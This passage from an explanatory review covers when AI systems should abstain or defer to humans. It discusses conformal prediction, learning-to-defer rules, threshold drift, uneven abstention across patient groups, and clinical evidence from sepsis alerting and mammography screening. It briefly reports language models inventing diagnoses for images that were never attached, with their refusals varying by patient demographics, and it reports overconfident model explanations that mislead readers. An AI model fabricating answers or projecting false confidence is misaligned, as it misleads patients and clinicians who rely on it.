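For a new scan, the set includes every answer with a score of 0.62 or less, which means a probability of at least 38%. If the model gives "bleed" 70% and "no bleed" 30%, the set contains only "bleed", and the model can answer. If it gives 55% and 45%, the set contains both, and the model should abstain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes this way of using conformal prediction for abstention, in which the system defers when the set is empty or larger than some limit.

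If the new scan comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being the highest, so the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce many sets too large to be useful.

The 90% applies to all sets, including those with both answers, which can't be wrong. If half of all scans get both answers, all the errors are in the other half, and up to 20% of the single answers could be wrong. A developer who wants to limit selective risk has to measure the errors among the single answers directly.

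The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but a hospital normally draws one and keeps it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a classifier of colon tissue many times with different small samples. With 10 cases per sample and a target of 90%, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained the correct answer less than 85% of the time. This is close to the expected rate. The cut-off is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten come from the lowest 85% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 cases per sample, shortfalls that large disappeared.

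A 90% average can also combine 95% for common patients with 70% for rare ones. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress, each with a range meant to contain the true values. For high-risk patients, ranges from standard conformal methods contained the true values less often than intended in 57 of 68 comparisons. In one cohort, using a single cut-off for everyone achieved the intended 90% rate overall but only 83% for patients with the most severe symptoms, whose course is harder to predict.

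Setting a separate cut-off for each group is a remedy only for groups with enough data, and small groups have too little. A target of 95% requires at least 19 calibration cases in each group. With only four, even using the highest score as the cut-off gives a success rate of 4/5, or 80%. For patients with two copies of a high-risk gene, separate cut-offs achieved 58% against a target of 95%, while the shared cut-off met it. Zhong and colleagues got close to the target for nearly every high-risk group by pooling data from several rounds of calibration and never letting a group's cut-off fall below the shared one.

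Separate cut-offs also require knowing which group a patient belongs to. Software can predict the group, but *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) points out that a minority patient wrongly placed in the majority gets a set that is too small and more likely to leave out the correct answer, while a majority patient wrongly placed in the minority only gets a larger set than necessary.

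### Learning to defer

Chow's rule with a fixed h treats reviewers as equally reliable on every case. In the worked example, deferring the 100 hardest cases reduces the expected loss only if reviewers err on fewer than 20% of them. If those scans are hard because the bleeds are faint, reviewers might err on 25%, and the expected loss per case would be 6 with deferral, compared with 5 if the model answered.

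Learning to defer replaces the fixed h with an estimate for each case. Developers collect past cases with the correct answer, the model's answer and a human expert's answer, and use them to train a component called a rejector, which decides whether the model or the expert should handle each new case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. This rule assumes that reviews are free. If they aren't, the expert's chance of being right has to exceed the model's by more than R/C, which is 5 percentage points in the example.

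Experts' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their system uses the time and the expert's recent record to defer to the expert less as the expert tires. On chest X-rays, it raised the average AUROC, a measure of ranking in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.84. But the expert was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

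The evidence on deferring to radiologists is mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings and the radiologists alone on 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer, which assigns each case to either the AI or a radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than using the AI for everything. Adding a third option, deferring the case and showing the radiologist the AI's opinion, raised accuracy to 97.5% while sending 38% of cases to a person.

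The best rejector did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. With that input, it is just a fixed list of which findings go to the AI and which go to a radiologist. A hospital could write such a list by hand after comparing its radiologists with the AI on each finding, and should try that before training anything more complicated. The dataset was small, however. The researchers also pooled the radiologists into one average reader, so the result is little help in choosing between individual doctors.

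Deferral can change how well people perform. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three common methods defer a disproportionate share of cases from whichever class is rare in the training data. On chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. To test how a lopsided mix of cases affects people, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to classify images of galaxies. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the images, but 62% when they made up nine tenths. They may have doubted their judgement after giving the same answer many times in a row. The effect may differ for radiologists, who have more training than these participants, but a developer should still measure h on the cases that the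 model defers, because reviewers' accuracy on an ordinary mix may be higher.

### Thresholds tuned on old data

A threshold that suits the data a developer chose it on may not suit new data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the conformal guarantee fails if the images or the mix of diagnoses changes, because a new case's score is then no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old scores.

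Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how much an outdated threshold can reduce accuracy. They set thresholds for a system that sorts users' requests by topic, aiming for at least 90% of its answers to be right. When requests that fitted none of the topics rose from about 6% of traffic to 30%, only 75% of the answers were right. Developers can correct for a known change in the mix by giving more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. This raised the share of right answers to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests.

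A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers was harder to repair. Reweighting did not help because the inputs looked the same as before. After a mild change, using fresh labels to choose a new threshold brought the share of correct answers back to 91% but roughly halved coverage. After a change twice as severe, no threshold met the target, and the system abstained on everything. Recalibration can therefore make a system safe again but leave it answering too few inputs to be useful, at which point the model needs retraining or replacement.

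Thresholds may not carry over between similar tasks either. Moon calibrated a confidence threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. When the models were supposed to be at least 75% sure, the threshold scored worse than just letting them say "I abstain".

### Unequal abstention across groups

Raising the threshold usually improves average accuracy on the cases the model answers, but accuracy for some groups may rise little or even fall. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets of images and text. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases answered raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model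 abstained more.

A stricter confidence threshold can make a model's remaining answers less accurate for a group when the model is confident and wrong about that group. One dataset studied by Jones and colleagues contained chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. Since the model labels these patients healthy with high confidence, a stricter threshold removes low-confidence correct answers first and leaves the confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues had better results when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, which requires group labels in the training data.

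Language models can also refuse unequally. *Hearsay* (2026) describes tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were asked to make a diagnosis from a medical image that was not attached. The right response was always to decline. In six of nine combinations of model and image type, whether the model declined or invented a diagnosis depended on the patient's stated demographics.

When a model abstains more often for some groups, people in those groups are more likely to go through a different decision process. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records. Their cases would go more often to a loan officer working without the model, with longer waits and less consistent decisions. The paper argues that this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK, and that showing the prediction with a warning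 is legally safer than withholding it.

Equal abstention rates are not always the right goal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict whether school pupils will answer questions correctly. The models abstained on 15–18% of predictions for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, which may mean that the older pupils were harder to predict. If so, forcing equal rates would make the models answer more of the cases they are likely to get wrong. It is more informative to compare each group's selective risk and how well the fallback serves the people whose cases the model declines.

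These comparisons need a lot of labelled cases. If a group has 5 errors in 100 answers, its true error rate could still be 10%, because a model with that rate would make 5 or fewer errors about 6% of the time. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true rate is 5%, it takes 179 answered cases to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10%. Testing fifty groups at once takes 450 cases in each, because more tests create more chances of a false pass. If the true rate is 9%, the requirement rises to 13,407 per group. Most hospitals will therefore have to choose a few important groups in advance and accept that they can't certify a group whose error rate is close to the limit.

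### Abstaining too often

A very cautious threshold can be worse than none. In the worked example, handing over every case costs 1,400, compared with 880 if the model never abstains. Developers who track only selective risk may not notice this.

A model can also answer questions when it should abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compared a medical language model's decisions with human judgements on 49 questions the researchers had altered. Annotators thought a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them or ask for more information. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 others where an answer was reasonable. Neither a low nor a high abstention rate shows that a model is deciding well, so the rate has to be checked against the cases where abstaining was the better choice.

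A feature that often abstains can still be worth keeping if it saves enough on the cases it does answer. In the example, each answer saves 1.4 minus 20 times the chance of error. At the best setting, the feature saves 880 compared with sending everything to reviewers, and 840 of that comes from the 700 easiest cases, so it would be worth keeping even if it answered only those. But if drift raised the chance of error to 7% or more in every group, the rule would send every case to reviewers, and the feature would save nothing while adding its running costs.

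## What clinical studies of abstention found

A model that declines hard cases usually looks more accurate on the cases it keeps, whether or not patients benefit. Most clinical studies of abstention are retrospective. Researchers run the model on past records, set aside the cases it would have declined and measure its errors on the rest. To learn whether abstention helps patients, researchers have to use the model in live care and follow all patients, including those whose cases it declined.

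### COMPOSER on past records

COMPOSER, the sepsis model from San Diego, reassesses each patient every hour and has three modules. The first reduces the weight of old measurements, because yesterday's blood test is a poorer guide to a patient's condition than one from an hour ago. It multiplies each value by

2 / (1 + e^(α²δ/24))

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the model learns for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a day-old value has a weight of about 0.54. The module measures values as distances from the average, so a lower weight moves an old reading towards that of a typical patient. It then compresses the whole record into a shorter list of numbers.

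The second module uses conformal prediction to compare the list with the stored septic and non-septic examples. It accepts the record if more than 5% of the examples in at least one set are as unusual as the new record, and otherwise marks it as indeterminate. The third module, a small neural network, calculates the risk of sepsis for the accepted records.

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 stays in emergency departments and intensive care units at two US health systems. (The abstract counts these as patients and the methods section as encounters, and one patient can have several.) Overall, the model rejected roughly 20% of non-septic time windows and 8% of septic ones, but it rejected more in intensive care (25–28% and 12–14%) than in emergency departments (14–16% and 7–10%). Septic windows were rejected less often partly by design, because the developers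 chose the stored examples using a score that penalises a missed case more than a false alarm.

The main evidence for abstention comes from comparing COMPOSER with a plain neural network at the second health system, whose data the developers had not used for training. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced 4.3 false alarms per 100 patient-hours, compared with 29.6 for the plain network, a reduction of 85.5%. In the emergency department, it produced 3.8 compared with 17.2, a reduction of 77.9%. The paper attributes these reductions to the indeterminate label, but the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's first module. Rejecting a quarter of the non-septic windows at random would remove only about a quarter of the false alarms, so the rest of the reduction must come either from rejections that fell mainly on would-be false alarms or from the other modules. Comparing COMPOSER with a copy that never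 abstains would separate these explanations.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Positive predictive value in intensive care was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network. If both caught a similar share of septic cases and COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms, the plain network's value should have been about 5%. The paper may have counted alarms differently for predictive value and for false alarms, since some of its calculations silence the model for six hours after each alarm. A reduction in false alarms is believable, but its size is uncertain. No clinician acted on these predictions, so the comparison can't show whether any patient was better off.

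### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the two years before with 1,152 from the five months after. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. They chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for just over half of the alerts and closed only about 6% without responding.

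The 17% relative fall in deaths is measured against a forecast. The in-hospital death rate fell from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5% after it, a relative fall of about 8%. A statistical model that accounted for the season, the number of patients and how ill they were predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER (plausible range 9.8% to 13.0%). The actual rate was 17% below that prediction, a difference of about 22 lives. Some adjustment is reasonable because the five months after the launch were mostly in winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier. Still, more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen.

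The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, an urban "safety net" hospital. Treatment improved at both. Staff completed the recommended set of blood tests, antibiotics and fluids for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. The alert may have caused this, but nurses may also have been quicker to call a doctor for patients who were obviously ill.

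Patients were probably better off with COMPOSER than without it, but the study can't show how much abstention contributed. The launch introduced the risk scores, alerts, staff training and abstention rule together, and both departments used the same version, so no group of patients had COMPOSER without abstention. Abstention may have helped by keeping false alarms rare enough for nurses to take alerts seriously, but the alert threshold and the pause of at least eight hours after each response also limited the number of alerts.

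The study also measured outcomes only for patients who had sepsis. Most of the patients COMPOSER abstains on don't have it, and abstention should help mainly by reducing unnecessary tests and antibiotics among them. A better test would randomly assign patients to a version that abstains or one that always gives a score. It would compare deaths, delays and unnecessary treatment between the groups, and report separate results for patients whose records differed from the model's training data.

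### Later work on sepsis

A later version, COMPOSER-LLM, refers uncertain cases to a second system. The original sends an alert when the risk score reaches 0.6, while the new version sends one immediately only if the score is above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

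*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* gives results for 1,746 past emergency visits and 754 visits during live use in May and June 2024.

| | COMPOSER, past visits | With second check, past visits | COMPOSER, live | With second check, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
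| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.7 | 0.87 | 3.4 | 0.86 |

The second check removed about three quarters of the false alarms in live use without lowering sensitivity. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on retained cases alone, because the figures cover all the patients, including the uncertain ones. Some of the remaining false alarms may also have been useful. Two of the study's authors reviewed 50 and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went out. But the study did not measure deaths or treatment, so it does not show whether the better alerts improved patients' health.

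In a later randomised trial at San Diego, language models assessed the care of patients with severe sepsis and gave clinicians quick feedback on it (UC San Diego Health, 2026). The trial doesn't fill the gap in the COMPOSER evidence because it tested feedback to staff and didn't compare abstaining with always answering. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the COMPOSER deployment, notes that few medical AI models reach randomised trials and that even fewer of those have shown a meaningful benefit.

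### Breast screening in simulation

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each set of mammograms independently, and a conference reviews the case if either finds it suspicious. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated having an AI make some of one radiologist's decisions. The AI gave each examination a score from 0 to 1. It cleared those below a low threshold as normal, flagged those above a high threshold as suspicious and left the rest to the radiologist.

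The researchers developed the system with data from six screening sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other sites. They weighted the results to match the share of cancers in a real screening programme.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
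| AI when confident, otherwise radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Same, with AI set to clear more and flag fewer | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Same, with AI set to clear fewer and flag more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the combination in the third row beat both because the AI's mistakes clustered in the middle of its range, where the radiologist took over. On the examinations where the AI was confident, it also did better than the radiologists had done on the same examinations. Confident cases tend to be easy for everyone, so high accuracy on them would not by itself show that the AI had an advantage. The last two rows show that the choice of thresholds can turn a gain in sensitivity into a slight loss.

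Every cancer in the data had been caught by at least one of the two original radiologists, so the simulation could not test the AI on cancers that both had missed. It also assumed that the radiologist would accept every confident decision by the AI, right or wrong. Vara, the company developing the system, funded the work. The results were a good reason to try the system in practice, which Vara and its partners then did.

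### Breast screening in live use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial use of Vara's system at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The software tagged some examinations as normal and gave no opinion on most of the others. If a radiologist called an examination normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning appeared and marked the suspicious area.

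Radiologists made every decision in PRAIM. They could read every examination and overrule every tag, so the study tested advice that the AI withheld in uncertain cases. The developers had used older German data to set thresholds that would tag 60% of examinations as normal and flag 1.5% as highly suspicious. The live figures were close to this, at 56.7% and 1.5%. By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's system needed a new threshold when British sites ran it on live cases.

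The statistically adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, and recalls were higher with the AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. The groups were not comparable because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, often after seeing its tag. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis, giving most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the AI software as without it, given the AI's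 tag and the radiologists involved. Several checks supported the adjusted results, but a randomised trial would not have needed this adjustment.

The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected warnings.

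The normal tags may have had a drawback. The cancers below are those that radiologists found despite the tag, and the rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Examinations tagged as normal | Read with AI software | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists may have looked less carefully at examinations tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds when the AI gave no opinion. Alternatively, they may have preferred to use their usual program for images that looked doubtful despite the tag. The difference is based on 45 cancers, so it could also be due to chance. If missed cancers explain the whole difference, the tags led radiologists in the AI group to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after a safety-net warning.

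The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The data came from live use, but these results are simulated, because radiologists did read the examinations tagged as normal. They might perform differently if they read only the doubtful and suspicious ones.

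Cancer was found in more women, but it is still unclear whether they were better off. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, so treating it can harm some women without helping them. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Earlier detection should reduce the number of cancers that appear between screening rounds, and the researchers plan to check this after two to three years of follow-up.

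### Choosing between the AI and the doctor

Other systems use confidence to choose between an AI's answer and a clinician's. CoDoC, published in 2023, does this with the confidence scores of an existing AI tool. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a related system that uses CT scans to judge how scarred a patient's liver is. It reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74–92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, while the model was better at early scarring, so each could cover some of the other's weaknesses. These results on test scans show how well the system staged the disease and how much reading it could save, but not whether patients got better treatment.

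### What gets deferred

A rise in accuracy can hide which patients a model leaves to someone else. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* was a deliberately hard retrospective test on digestive-tract images, in which accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when only the most confident quarter of predictions was counted. The researchers trained an ensemble on 837 images of one size and tested it on 5,909 images of other sizes. The change in images reduced its AUROC to 0.723, from 0.994 on a random split of the same collection.

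In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, abstention raised sensitivity to 0.611, from a figure for all images that the paper gives as 0.417 in one place and 0.461 in another. The published rates imply that about 525 of the roughly 1,480 images on which the model did not abstain were abnormal, and that it classified about 200 of those as normal. A clinic that trusted the model's confident answers would not review those 200 images again.

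The model's most uncertain predictions were mainly on images of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that can be subtle. Its predictions were more confident for polyps and severe inflammation of the gullet. Sending subtle cases to a specialist is sensible, but three quarters of all images would have to be sent. The study also tested models on images of the larynx, where the most confident quarter of predictions were all correct. That quarter covers only about 18 of the 73 patients, and a model with a true error rate of 15% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right.

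Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three types of model to outline liver tumours on CT scans. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 0 if the model's outline and the expert's don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly. On 118 scans from other hospitals, the best model averaged 0.366. Deferring the 35 scans with the lowest confidence raised the average to 0.516 and cut the share of complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%.

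No outline improved. The average score rose because it now covered only the 83 retained scans and left out the deferred ones, which averaged 0.01. The median tumour volume was 1.9 mL in the deferred scans and 27 mL in the retained ones, and two thirds of the deferred scans had less than 5 mL of tumour. Tumours this small were rare in the training data, where only 1.9% of patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% in the external test.

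Deferral could still protect patients, because a radiologist would know to examine those scans. The model had outlined nothing on 22 of the 35, which a busy doctor might take to mean there was no tumour. Every scan in the test contained a tumour, so an empty outline was always a mistake. But in ordinary practice, a model should outline nothing on a healthy liver. A rule that defers every empty outline would send all of those scans to radiologists too, so the share of deferred scans could be much higher than 30%.

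One of the three models, a transformer (the type of network that language models also use), was much less suited to abstention. When it failed completely, its highest confidence anywhere in the scan averaged about 98%, compared with 41–46% for the other two. It never returned an empty outline, but on 26 of the 118 scans it outlined only the wrong places. For this model, a threshold that kept 70% of scans in a set of 15 patients kept only 41% in the larger set, while the other two models kept somewhat more than intended. The study shows that confidence can be used to find failures, but not that patients benefit, because Kutlu and colleagues did not test what radiologists would do with the deferred scans.

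### When clinics have to handle the rejected cases

Beede and colleagues (2020) studied an AI system that screened photographs of patients' eyes in working clinics in Thailand. The system abstained by rejecting photographs that it could not grade. These rejections burdened the clinics, because a nurse then had to take another photograph or send the patient to a specialist, who might be far away.

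Retrospective studies leave out the extra work that declined cases create, because those cases drop out of the calculation. Suppose a clinic photographs 60 patients a day, the system rejects 12 of the photographs, and each retake takes five minutes. The clinic needs an extra hour of a nurse's time every day, even if every retake succeeds. If half the retakes fail, six patients a day need to see a specialist, and some may never go. For those patients, a model that declines uncertain cases could be worse than one that gives a less certain answer on the spot.

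## Showing uncertainty to users or hiding it

The Thai clinics got no result for a photograph that the system could not grade. A developer can also show users an uncertain answer, with or without a warning. Experiments show that some warnings make people more careful, while others do not improve accuracy or even make people agree with the AI more often.

### Forms a warning can take

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and its answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. The developer has at least six ways to handle that uncertainty.

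| Display | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "70% confident" | Decide whether 70% is enough, and whether to believe it |
| Category | "Low confidence" | Trust the developer's cut-off |
| Words in the answer | "I'm not sure, but I think so" | Guess how much doubt the words express |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | Work out which answers are wrong |
| Highlighted passage | Doubtful words in red | Judge whether those words affect the decision |
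| No output | "Ask a pharmacist" | Get the answer elsewhere |

Showing uncertainty as a number gives users the most information but leaves the decision to them. *CURE-AI*, a framework for clinical software, gives the example of a 20% uncertainty, which may be acceptable in low-stakes triage but should send a decision about cancer surgery to a human. If the feature shows a category instead, the developer makes this judgement in advance, for instance by using Chow's rule to set a cut-off. A user with more at stake than the developer assumed then can't see how close the case was to the cut-off.

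Words that express confidence are easy to read but imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a trivia answer depending on how it began. They never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", and relied on those that began "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. The rates for "I'm fairly sure it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's" were 68% and 52%, although the two phrases mean much the same. That difference may be due to chance, because the published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

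A general disclaimer appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help users tell them apart. Labels that only mark text as AI-written, like Apple's on its notification summaries, have the same limitation.

### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Without a warning, people judge an answer by how it reads, and they judge poorly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a language model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's own token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Readers' estimates, based on its explanations, had an AUROC of only 0.59. Results were similar for two other models.

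Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that overconfident explanations come partly from training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that overconfidence may arise because a model that has already produced an answer goes on to generate text that supports it.

The researchers also had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that reports its confidence accurately, they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates became more accurate, but the answers they chose did not, because most of them knew too little about the subject. When they overruled GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, an older Google model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was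 right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is therefore most useful to someone who has another way to find the answer.

### Doubt in the wording of an answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

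When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants' agreement with it fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt changed agreement to 77.6% and accuracy to 67.9%, but these smaller differences could be due to chance. Participants without AI were right 74.2% of the time, though the AI in this comparison was designed to be wrong half the time. The next table shows how often participants were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

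| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answer from an AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Answer with first-person doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Answer without doubt, same group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Answer with impersonal doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Answer without doubt, same group | 94.8% | 32.8% |

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt gave no information about which ones were wrong. It can only have helped by making people more careful, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. Extra care would help less with a system that is usually right.

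A developer can also use these figures to estimate when to withhold an answer. Compared with no AI, a right answer from the AI that never expressed doubt raised accuracy by about 11 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 32. Such an answer does more harm than good if it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, a right answer raised accuracy by 11 points and a wrong one lowered it by 13, so the threshold rises to about 47%. These are rough estimates from eight questions and an exploratory analysis. The participants could also search the web, and people with a worse alternative would do better to accept answers with a higher chance of being wrong.

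### Scores and highlighted words

More detailed displays of uncertainty have done less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

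Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%) as for right ones, perhaps because people assumed the unmarked words were reliable. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged, but people checked less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

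The wording in the earlier experiment may have worked better because it replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, where readers could hardly miss it. Also, the later experiment used scores from a real model, and Villavicencio and colleagues point out that such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong.

In Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%. Miscalibrated scores improved it by 2%, which could be due to chance. People accepted wrong advice when the AI's stated confidence was high and rejected good advice when it was low.

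### Clinicians who see the AI's uncertainty

Expertise only partly protects users from a wrong answer shown without a warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

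Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested whether showing uncertainty helps. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, 100 times with an AI's advice and 100 times without. Half of them saw only the AI's prediction of whether the pills matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind it. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy to 79% to produce enough errors to study. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

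| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles | No AI | AI advice only | Advice and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right medicine, AI accepts | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right medicine, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong medicine, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong medicine, AI accepts | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Showing uncertainty slightly lowered overall accuracy. Lester and colleagues still prefer it, partly because it protected pharmacists from advice to approve the wrong medicine. The evidence for that protection is weak because it comes from two bottles and 15 pharmacists per group, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two correct decisions (23 versus 25). The 22 wrong medicines that the AI rejected are better evidence.

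The published rates imply that a pharmacist missed about 1.2 of the 24 wrong medicines with the uncertainty chart and 2.3 without it. They also imply that a pharmacist needlessly rejected 5.7 of the 76 right medicines with the chart and 3.5 without it. The chart is therefore worth having if a missed error is more than about twice as bad as a needless rejection, which it surely is.

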